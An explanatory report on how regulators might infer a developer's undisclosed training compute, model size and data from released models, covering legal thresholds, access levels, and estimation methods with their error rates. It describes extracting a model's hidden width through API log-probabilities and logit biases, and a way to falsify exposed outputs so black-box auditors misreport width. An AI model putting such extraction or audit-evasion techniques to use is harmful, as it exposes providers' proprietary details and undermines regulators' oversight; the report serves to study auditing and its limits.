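# What regulators can infer about a developer's hidden training choices from released models

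## What regulators can see and what developers keep private

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its answers depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Several laws attach duties to how much computing power the developer used in training, what data it used, and whether it handled personal information properly. Regulators mostly see the finished model, and often only its answers. Inferring hidden training choices means using that evidence to work out what the developer did.

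California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Anthropic had not published the training compute of its Claude models, so outsiders could only guess which ones exceeded that threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 and that outsiders generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's Chinese technology report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, then cut his estimate to roughly a quarter of its earlier value, which would put the series below the threshold.

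"Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may be among them. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing this much had a downside.

### How developers make a language model

Developers start by collecting text from the web, books and code, removing duplicates and junk, and deciding how to mix the rest. They keep the contents of the final mix private. This matters for copyright and privacy, but also for computing power, because better text can substitute for more computation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer recipes. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations,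 a ten-millionth of the Californian threshold, so the ratio may well differ for big models.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the collected text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developer chooses how many weights to have, how to connect them (the architecture), how much text to use and which chips to run. Together these choices determine the training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations required to train the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about half a year to perform 10^26 operations.

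Developers track this stage by pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw model predicts text. Laboratories rarely share it, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Developers can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data changes the result much. Its use leaves no obvious sign to users.

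Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. The developer decides where these examples come from, which is sometimes another company's model (distillation). Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and rarely more than about 14%. Partly for that reason, they think regulators should count only pretraining compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead describes a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data.

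In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developer privately chooses what the rule rewards and penalises, and this choice probably shapes the model's objectives more than anything else does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A regulator who knew everything about the pretraining of these two models would still miss most of the difference between them.

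Developers decide what to expose when they release a model. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, as with Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, while others keep the weights private and sell access to a service. The service may include hidden instructions, filters, or a router that sends different questions to different models, so a regulator that believes it is testing one model may be testing several. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as becoming more restrictive about their data and architectures as competition grows.

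### The choices that carry legal duties

Only some of these choices have legal consequences. Compute has the clearest rules because it is a single number, and Heim and Koessler describe the European duties that follow from it. California lawmakers left much of the detail to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that because developers hold most of the expertise, they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

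| Training choice | Rule | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Articles 51, 52 and 55 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| Compute above 10^26 FLOP | California SB 53 | Disclose risk practices, report serious incidents |
| Training data | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Publish a summary of the training content and keep a copyright policy |
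| Use of personal data | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 17 | Erase a person's data on a valid request |
| Training objective | EU AI Act, Annex XI | Document what the model is designed to optimise for |

### The evidence a regulator may hold

With black-box access, the most limited kind, a regulator can only send questions to a model and read its answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the external regulator as the typical investigator at this level, since deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that there are too many possible questions for sampling to cover efficiently, that results vary with how an evaluator asks, and that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors (behaviours that only a secret trigger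 sets off).

Some services also reveal log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000, a tester who sees only text would need around 100,000 answers to estimate that probability to within about a tenth of its value. A service that reveals log-probabilities returns it in one reply, as −6.9, the natural logarithm of 0.001. Testers can also record response times without sending extra queries. Response times tend to rise with the size of the model, but they also rise when the servers are busy or the chips are slow, so testers need to interpret them carefully.

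White-box access means having the weights and being able to observe the model's internal computations, which is also how *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term. A regulator with this access can count the weights instead of estimating their number. But the number of tokens in the training text isn't recorded in the weights, and without it the regulator can't directly calculate the training compute.

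Documents can provide information that regulators can't get from the released model. They include the model cards that developers publish at release, filings with regulators and summaries of training data. Developers write these documents themselves, so their value depends on whether anyone else can check them.

Access to a developer's training records, data, staff and systems beyond the model itself lets someone check the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list dozens of possible sources, including logs of training runs, hardware configurations, board minutes and interviews with employees. With compute records, for example, an auditor can compare the figure a company declared with the figure its machines logged. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, but they say auditors could rule out serious deception by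 the company only at the top level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

An evaluator with inside access may also be unable to share what it saw. The nonprofit evaluator METR got deep access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers.

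The literature uses terms for access inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, and "grey-box" can mean access to log-probabilities in one paper and to a customer's usage logs in another. It is clearer to reserve "white-box" for access to the weights and internal computations and to put training data under inside access.

### Errors, bounds and identifiability

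A regulator who relies on this evidence can accuse innocent developers and miss guilty ones. In a hypothetical case, a regulator tests 200 models for the use of a forbidden dataset, which 20 of the developers used. The test flags 5% of the developers who didn't use the dataset (the false positive rate) and 60% of those who did (the detection probability). It will therefore flag about 9 innocent developers and 12 offenders, so 9 of the 21 accusations are false, even though the false positive rate is only 5%.

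The regulator could demand stronger evidence before it accuses anyone. If this lowers the false positive rate to 1% and the detection probability to 30%, the regulator will flag about 6 offenders and 2 innocent developers, and miss 14 offenders. Which setting is better depends on what follows an accusation, because false alarms are more acceptable when the regulator requests documents than when it imposes a fine.

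An analyst can estimate a quantity such as training compute with a point estimate or a lower bound. A point estimate is a single best guess, preferably with an error range. If an analyst puts a model's compute at 3 × 10^26 operations but could be wrong by a factor of four either way, the true figure lies between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^27. The Californian threshold falls inside that range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the model crossed it. A lower bound is less specific, but it can prove that a model crossed a threshold. Evidence that training took at least 4 × 10^25 operations puts a model over the European threshold, however much higher the real figure is. The same evidence leaves the Californian question open, and no lower bound can show that a developer stayed *under* a threshold. Evidence about training data has similar limits. Proof that one novel was in the training set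 doesn't show which other works were, and failing to find the novel doesn't show that it was absent.

More evidence doesn't always help regulators. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) separates two obstacles that are easy to confuse. The first is sampling error. A regulator tests a model on a finite set of cases, and a model that fails on one set might pass on another, but more testing reduces this error. The second is that the developer knows things it doesn't reveal, and asking more questions may not help with that.

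A training choice is identifiable if a regulator could determine it given enough of the available kind of evidence. P(A) is the probability distribution of everything the regulator could observe if the developer made choice A, and P(B) is the same distribution for choice B. If P(A) and P(B) differ, the regulator can tell the choices apart with enough evidence. If they are equal, any test for A flags A and B equally often, so its detection probability equals its false positive rate and it does no better than chance.

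Nesov made two guesses about Claude Opus 4 and checked them against Anthropic's likely profit margin on serving the model. His old guess was 650 billion active weights per token and 120 training tokens per active weight. His new one is 450 billion and 60. Both can fit the margin if the assumptions about number format and chip utilization also change. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per training token, training took about 3 × 10^26 operations under the old guess and about 7 × 10^25 under the new one. An analyst can't choose between the guesses from prices alone, but having the weights would help a lot, because the analyst could count them.

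In other cases, regulators can't infer a training choice even from the weights. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a file of a million worked solutions. If the developer's own AI system generated the file, the operations used to generate it count towards the total described in Recital 111, but if the developer bought the same file from human writers, there are no such operations to count. The training, the weights and the model's answers would be identical in both cases, so only records or people inside the company could show where the file came from.

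### Hidden facts and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two kinds of information asymmetry, hidden facts and hidden actions, and AI regulators face both. A hidden fact is something already true of a developer that the regulator doesn't know, such as what compliance would cost the developer or how efficient its methods are. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but admitted it has no access to their figures. A hidden action is something the developer does unobserved, such as training on pirated books or skipping a privacy safeguard.

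Singh and colleagues treat a developer's private information as its "type", the economists' word for a hidden fact, and ask what terms would make the market worth entering only for developers who comply. This approach fits a model that already exists, because the developer can no longer change what went into it. Before training starts, compliance is still an action the developer can choose, and it can weigh the savings from breaking a rule against the chance of detection and the size of the fine.

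Hidden costs and hidden actions call for different remedies. A penalty can't change what compliance costs a company, but a regulator can sometimes learn about that cost by offering several sets of terms and seeing which one the company chooses. Penalties can change actions, but only if breaking the rule makes punishment more likely. If the released model would be the same whether or not the developer broke the rule, testing it doesn't help, and deterrence has to come from records, inspections or employees willing to talk.

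## Estimating a model's size and architecture

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, and regulators care about it partly because training compute depends on it. Two more numbers, depth and width, describe the architecture of most language models. Depth is the number of layers that text passes through, and width is the length of the list of numbers the model uses to represent each token between layers. An open model with 8 billion weights might have 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

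### How output scores reveal a model's width

To choose the next token, a model condenses the prompt into a final list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's width. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the vector has numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Meta's first Llama models, for example, computed 32,000 scores from at most 8,192 numbers.

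Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four words and a width of two. If the hidden vector is (a, b), the model scores "yes" as a, "no" as b, "maybe" as a + b and "never" as 2a − b. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5), which give these scores:

| Word | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| maybe | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

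A tester who sees only the scores can work out that column C is twice column A plus column B. The column for any further prompt would also be a mixture of A and B. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns needed to build all the others, and here it is two, the same as the model's width.

A model's token scores for many prompts form a table Q = WH. W is the fixed table of weights, with one row per token and d columns, where d is the model's width. Each column of H is the hidden vector from one prompt. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if W and H both have rank d, which takes at least d prompts. Rounding errors in real scores add a little spurious variation, so testers compute the singular values of Q, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and count those before the sudden drop.

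In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues first tried this on six open models and came within one dimension of the true width on five. On GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the width, though usually a very tight one.

Commercial services didn't show every token's score, but some revealed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. A tester could push four tokens at a time into the top five by adding a large bias to them, then read their log-probabilities and subtract the bias. Carlini and colleagues worked through the vocabulary this way and recovered the exact widths of five OpenAI models, which OpenAI confirmed. The models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048 and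 cost $1 and $2 to measure. Two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800 to measure, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those widths.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the apparent rank. That guess is plausible, but developers don't always choose powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536.

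Width doesn't determine size either. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that the model had about 7 billion weights, since most open models of that width do, but said the total could be much higher if OpenAI used a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. The weights used for a given token, called active weights, are therefore only part of the total.

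Carlini and colleagues warned OpenAI and Google before publishing, and both companies changed their interfaces to block the technique or make it more expensive. Most commercial services now reveal only the log-probability of the token the model produced, and no longer accept logit biases.

### Measuring width and depth through a restricted interface

A tester can still fill in a table of scores under these restrictions by sending the same prompt many times, because the model chooses tokens at random and so returns different ones. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called NightVision. The method sends 20,000 prompts, each made of five random characters from scripts and symbol sets such as Arabic, Braille and emoji. No continuation of such a string is much more likely than the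 others, so the model's choices spread over a large part of its vocabulary.

In a technique they call common-set prompting, Ellis and colleagues repeat each prompt up to a million times and record every token that appears, with its log-probability. Some tokens never appear for some prompts, so they delete the emptiest rows and columns from the resulting table until it has no gaps. The remaining tokens, called the common set, have each appeared at least once for every remaining prompt. The common set must contain more tokens than the model's width, or the table will be too small for its rank to reach the width. Using log-probabilities instead of scores adds at most one to the rank, because the two differ only by a constant for each prompt.

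Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion weights. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%. One possible reason is that the singular values decline smoothly in these smaller tables, so the cut-off is hard to place. With too few samples, the method can also give only a lower bound, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.1 8B.

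To estimate depth, they time the service's response to long prompts that require almost no writing. They model the response time as

T ≈ βLℓ²d + α,

where L is the depth, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width, while β and α depend on the hardware and software. They fit β and α on open models whose dimensions they know, then solve for the unknown model's L. For the parameter count they assume that the model has the same internal proportions as Llama 3 8B, which gives roughly 2Vd + 13Ld² weights for a vocabulary of V tokens. With 128,000 tokens, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives 8.0 billion.

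For models above three billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were each off by about 53% on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width. Most of that error must come from the timing and the assumed proportions. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different value of β from the others, and an outsider wouldn't know which value suits a secret model on a company's own servers. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that these error rates hold for the much larger models that regulators worry about most.

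NightVision is also expensive. For models with billions of weights, it needs more than 2 × 10^11 tokens, and typically about 4 × 10^11, which is 12 to 190 times as many as Carlini and colleagues' technique would use. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $200,000 at the low end and $400,000 for a typical model. Each request uses only about 40 tokens, so even the low end requires around five billion requests, which would take 58 days at a thousand requests a second. The provider could easily notice this traffic. A regulator able to make the provider switch biases back on could get a better answer for much less money.

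### Estimating size from obscure facts

A model can work out that 17 × 24 is 408 without having seen the problem before, but it can reliably give the year a little-known bridge opened only if training stored that year in its weights. Earlier experiments suggest that each weight holds around two to four bits of factual knowledge, so a model's size limits how many facts it can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this limit to estimate a model's size from its ordinary text answers.

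Li wrote 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask when a museum, journal or town was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Li ran the questions on six models of different capability and sorted them by the weakest model that answered correctly. The hardest tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers.

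Li then plotted the scores of 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, against the logarithm of their size. The fitted line rises 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the size at which the line reaches that model's score, so a score 4.8 points higher doubles the estimate.

Li checked the line by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three of the actual size. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Li concedes that this is wider than the uncertainty of estimates based on prices and response speeds. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

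An earlier version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the claim spread on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's code for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. One was that the code reset negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Tier scores could be negative because the original scoring subtracted points for wrong answers. Small models give more wrong answers, so the reset raised their scores and made accuracy appear to climb more slowly with size. As a result, a high score translated into a much larger size estimate.

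They also flagged 131 questions, mostly hard ones, as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC took the size of the change as evidence that the method was unreliable for closed models, and they didn't present 1.5 trillion as the right answer.

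Li accepted the criticism in the comments and said that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days. Li also reported that other choices of penalty, reset and calibration models gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper drops the penalty, removes 89 faulty questions and reports ranges.

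The revision is an improvement, but its ranges are probably still too narrow. They measure how far open models scatter around one line under one scoring rule, and Li's list shows that changing such choices can change the size estimate for GPT-5.5 more than fivefold. The fit to open models doesn't show which rule is right. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a milder penalty that fitted the open models better than any version on Li's list, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed quite low to them. The top of the line is based on only two sizes of open model, about 1 and 1.6 trillion weights, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is well above both.

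### Lower bounds from famous books

A lower bound is enough for an investigator who only needs to show that a model exceeds some size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives one from texts that nearly every developer's training data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Larger models memorise more of these texts, so they predict the next word in them more accurately.

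Nikolić took 37 such texts and cut 100 fragments from each at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Each model had to supply the next word, with the instruction worded five ways. Four obscure recent works served as a baseline for ordinary guessing. The test takes 123,000 prompts and a few million tokens, a tiny fraction of what NightVision uses.

Each model's results are a list of 444 accuracies. Nikolić reduces the list to one number, the weighted combination that varies most between models. He then fits a curve that predicts size from that number, using 19 open models of known size that aren't mixture-of-experts models. When he left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's actual size, so he halves the curve's estimate to get a lower bound.

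He also compares the unknown model directly with each of the 19. For example, if it predicts the texts significantly better than a model with 111 billion weights, he infers that it has at least 111 billion. To test significance, he averages the difference in accuracy on each of the 37 texts, then checks how often randomly flipping the signs of those averages would produce an equally large total. When this test indicated that one model of known size was larger than another, it was correct about 91% of the time. His final lower bound is the higher of the results from the two methods.

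Nikolić tried the procedure on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, and the bound never exceeded the true total. With so few models, though, the failure rate could still be as high as about 17% (at 95% confidence). The bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For two models with a trillion weights each, the bound was 405 billion for Kimi K2.5 but only 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo v2 Pro.

Among closed models, the bound was 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Nikolić infers from the two GPT results that OpenAI has kept its models under a strict size ceiling, but the bounds don't support that conclusion. Four of the open models also had a bound of exactly 111 billion, and their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion. GPT-5.4 could therefore be several times the size of GPT-4.1 and still get the same bound.

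### What can distort the estimates

Refusals have the largest effect on Li's method, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that never stored the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Overall, Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, which on Li's line corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size. Li thinks refusals explain most of this gap, and suggests treating the size estimates for such models as lower bounds.

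A regulator shouldn't treat the line's estimate as a lower bound, because it can also be too high. The line predicts about 490 billion weights for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion. Nikolić's bounds are more reliable as lower bounds, since a model that refuses to complete a famous passage scores lower on accuracy, which makes the bound weaker but not false. Refusals should affect NightVision least, because it needs the probabilities of arbitrary tokens rather than correct answers.

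A change in training data is harder to detect. If developers had learned to store more facts in each weight, newer models would score higher on Li's questions about obscure facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version of this result held up in several tests by Sturb and LawrenceC. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month. Knowledge of obscure facts is therefore a much steadier guide to size than general ability.

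But that trend is an average over past models, and an individual developer can depart from it. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expected companies to train less on rare facts as they use more synthetic data, which would make their models look smaller than they are.

Nikolić's bounds could err in the opposite direction. If a developer trained on the classics more often than others did, its model's accuracy could rise enough to push the bound above the true size. As evidence that exposure is uniform, Nikolić reports that models largely agree on which of the 37 texts are easiest, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. But repeating all 37 texts equally often would leave their order of difficulty much the same, so this check could fail to detect the extra training.

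A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total weights and the smaller number active for each token, and a method may estimate one better than the other. Li found that total weights explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores and active weights only 41%, presumably because training stores facts across all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC think this comparison exaggerates the difference because the models in the sample have similar active counts. In the original paper, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total weights and 1.69 with active weights.

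Estimating training compute requires the number of active weights. An accurate count of total weights wouldn't give that number, but it would set an upper limit on it. Nesov's guess of 450 billion active weights for Claude Opus 4 is nearly twice Li's central estimate of 236 billion total weights for the later Claude Opus 4.8. Unless Anthropic made the later model much smaller, at least one figure is wrong. Li's is a likely candidate because the newer Opus models refuse far more often.

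NightVision estimated width more accurately for mixture-of-experts models than for others, with an average error of 9%. But the formula for the parameter count doesn't include the number of experts, which can vary widely between models of the same width and depth. Ellis and colleagues say they haven't tested the timing step on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them.

Providers can defeat some of these methods by changing the interface again. If a service stops revealing log-probabilities, NightVision can't measure width, and random delays would make its timings less useful. Li's and Nikolić's methods need only text, so they are harder to block, but they still depend on the settings a provider offers. Nikolić had to leave out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series because he couldn't switch off their reasoning, which might have made them more accurate. A service that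 looked up answers on the web without disclosing it would inflate Li's estimates in the same way.

A provider could also leave the interface open and falsify what it reveals. Carlini and colleagues showed how to add columns to a model's final table of weights and feed them random noise too weak to change the answers noticeably. This made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. A regulator with the weights and the code that runs them could find the extra columns, but one with only black-box access might report the false width as an exact measurement.

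## Estimating how much computing power was used in training

Analysts estimate training compute either from the size of the model and its training text or from the chips used to train it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group with a public database of AI models, uses both methods. Both involve simple arithmetic, but a developer can keep almost all of the inputs secret.

### The two formulas

To process one token, a language model multiplies each active weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight. During training it also works backwards through its layers to find out how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore

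C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

The other formula starts from the hardware:

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

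Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. In large runs it is usually 30–50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI said that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of V100 chip time, equivalent to 250 chips running for ten days. Epoch AI multiplied this chip time by the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and by an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

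Epoch AI also had to assume that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so the same chip time can mean very different amounts of computation. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model on one V100 chip for a week but didn't give the number format, so the compute is uncertain by a factor of about four.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. But that guess adds little error. If true utilisation is between 30% and 50%, an analyst who assumes 39% will be off by a factor of at most 1.3. An investigator who knew the type and number of chips, the number format and the length of the training run could make a good estimate without knowing anything about the model.

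### Where outsiders get the numbers

If a developer publishes none of these figures, outsiders can start by estimating the model's size from its prices. Reading a customer's prompt takes about two operations per active weight per token, and the price presumably covers the chip time. Suppose an analyst concludes that reading a million tokens costs the provider $1.25. If chips rent for $2 an hour, have a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% utilisation, the model has about 450 billion active weights. At 65% utilisation, it has about 730 billion. To estimate training compute, the analyst also has to guess the profit margin included in the price and the number of training tokens.

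Speed provides similar evidence. Chips must read a model's active weights from memory to generate each new token, so a fast model probably has fewer active weights. But a provider can also make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips.

Some analysts look at the hardware a model probably runs on. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guessed that Anthropic built Claude Mythos for Google's TPUv7 chips, and that it might therefore have about 10 trillion weights. The commenter assumed that roughly one weight in eight was active, or 1.25 trillion in total. One objection in the discussion was that the open model Kimi K2 activates only about one in 30. At that ratio, Mythos would have about 330 billion active weights, and its estimated training compute would fall by nearly three quarters for the same number of training tokens.

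Regulators can use a reported training cost in place of the chip count. At the same illustrative price and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI used this approach for the French model Mistral Large, with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway, and estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

Company-wide spending is much less useful. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At the illustrative price, that would pay for about 7 × 10^27 operations, 70 times the Californian threshold. But the total also includes serving customers and running experiments, so it gives only a very loose upper limit on the computing power used in any one training run. Counting the chips a company owns doesn't help much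 either, because some developers mostly rent theirs, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains.

Test scores are the most indirect evidence. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model with undisclosed compute, and takes the median of these estimates across the tests. Epoch AI checked this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

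Curves that estimate training compute from benchmark scores go out of date as developers learn to get higher scores from the same compute. A newer model then appears to have used more compute than it did, which is why Epoch AI gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also gave none for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they score higher partly by computing for longer when they answer.

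### Epoch AI's estimates for two Claude models

Epoch AI calls an estimate of training compute "confident" if the 90% interval extends by a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" if it extends by a factor of 10, and "speculative" if it extends by a factor of 31. If a developer reports everything except the utilisation, the estimate is still "confident". An estimate that relies on plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time is usually "speculative".

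Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, from around the middle of 2025, contains 33 models, plus another 22 that Epoch AI thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule out. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 operations, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. It based this on Anthropic's comments that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Anthropic had also told the business professor Ethan Mollick that it wasn't a 10^26 model, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. 3.7 Sonnet therefore appears to fall between the European and Californian thresholds, but both ends of the range depend on what the company chose to say.

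Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 1–4 × 10^25 operations, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4 was larger than 3.5 Sonnet and so almost certainly took more. It estimated that Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

Epoch AI graded this estimate "speculative". If the grade has its usual meaning, the 90% interval runs from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, far wider than the range in the explanation. The narrower range puts Opus 4 clearly above the European threshold, but the wider one extends below it. The list names its other grades differently from the database's documentation, so "speculative" may not mean the same in both. A regulator would have to find out what the grade means here before relying on the figure.

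### How errors combine

Suppose an analyst estimates N and D separately, each with a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 3 either way. The product would be off by a factor of 9 if both estimates were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, but that seldom happens if the errors are independent.

Errors that multiply are easiest to handle as logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Assume that both errors are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so each estimate has a standard deviation of

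σ = ln 3 / 1.645 ≈ 0.67.

The squares of independent standard deviations add, so for the product

σ = √(0.67² + 0.67²) ≈ 0.94.

The 90% interval for C therefore extends a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.94) ≈ 4.7 above and below the estimate. For an estimate of 10^26 operations, the interval runs from about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so a regulator can be 95% sure that a developer crossed a threshold only if the lower end of the interval reaches it. With an error factor of 4.7, the estimate must be at least 4.7 × 10^26 for the Californian threshold and 4.7 × 10^25 for the European one. To be 95% sure that a model stayed under the Californian threshold of 10^26, the regulator needs an estimate below about 2.1 × 10^25. If the estimate falls between 2.1 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^26, the regulator cannot be 95%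 sure whether the model crossed the Californian threshold.

| Error factor (90% interval) | Estimate needed to be 95% sure of more than 10^25 | Estimate needed to be 95% sure of more than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ("confident") | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 4.7 (the example above) | 4.7 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
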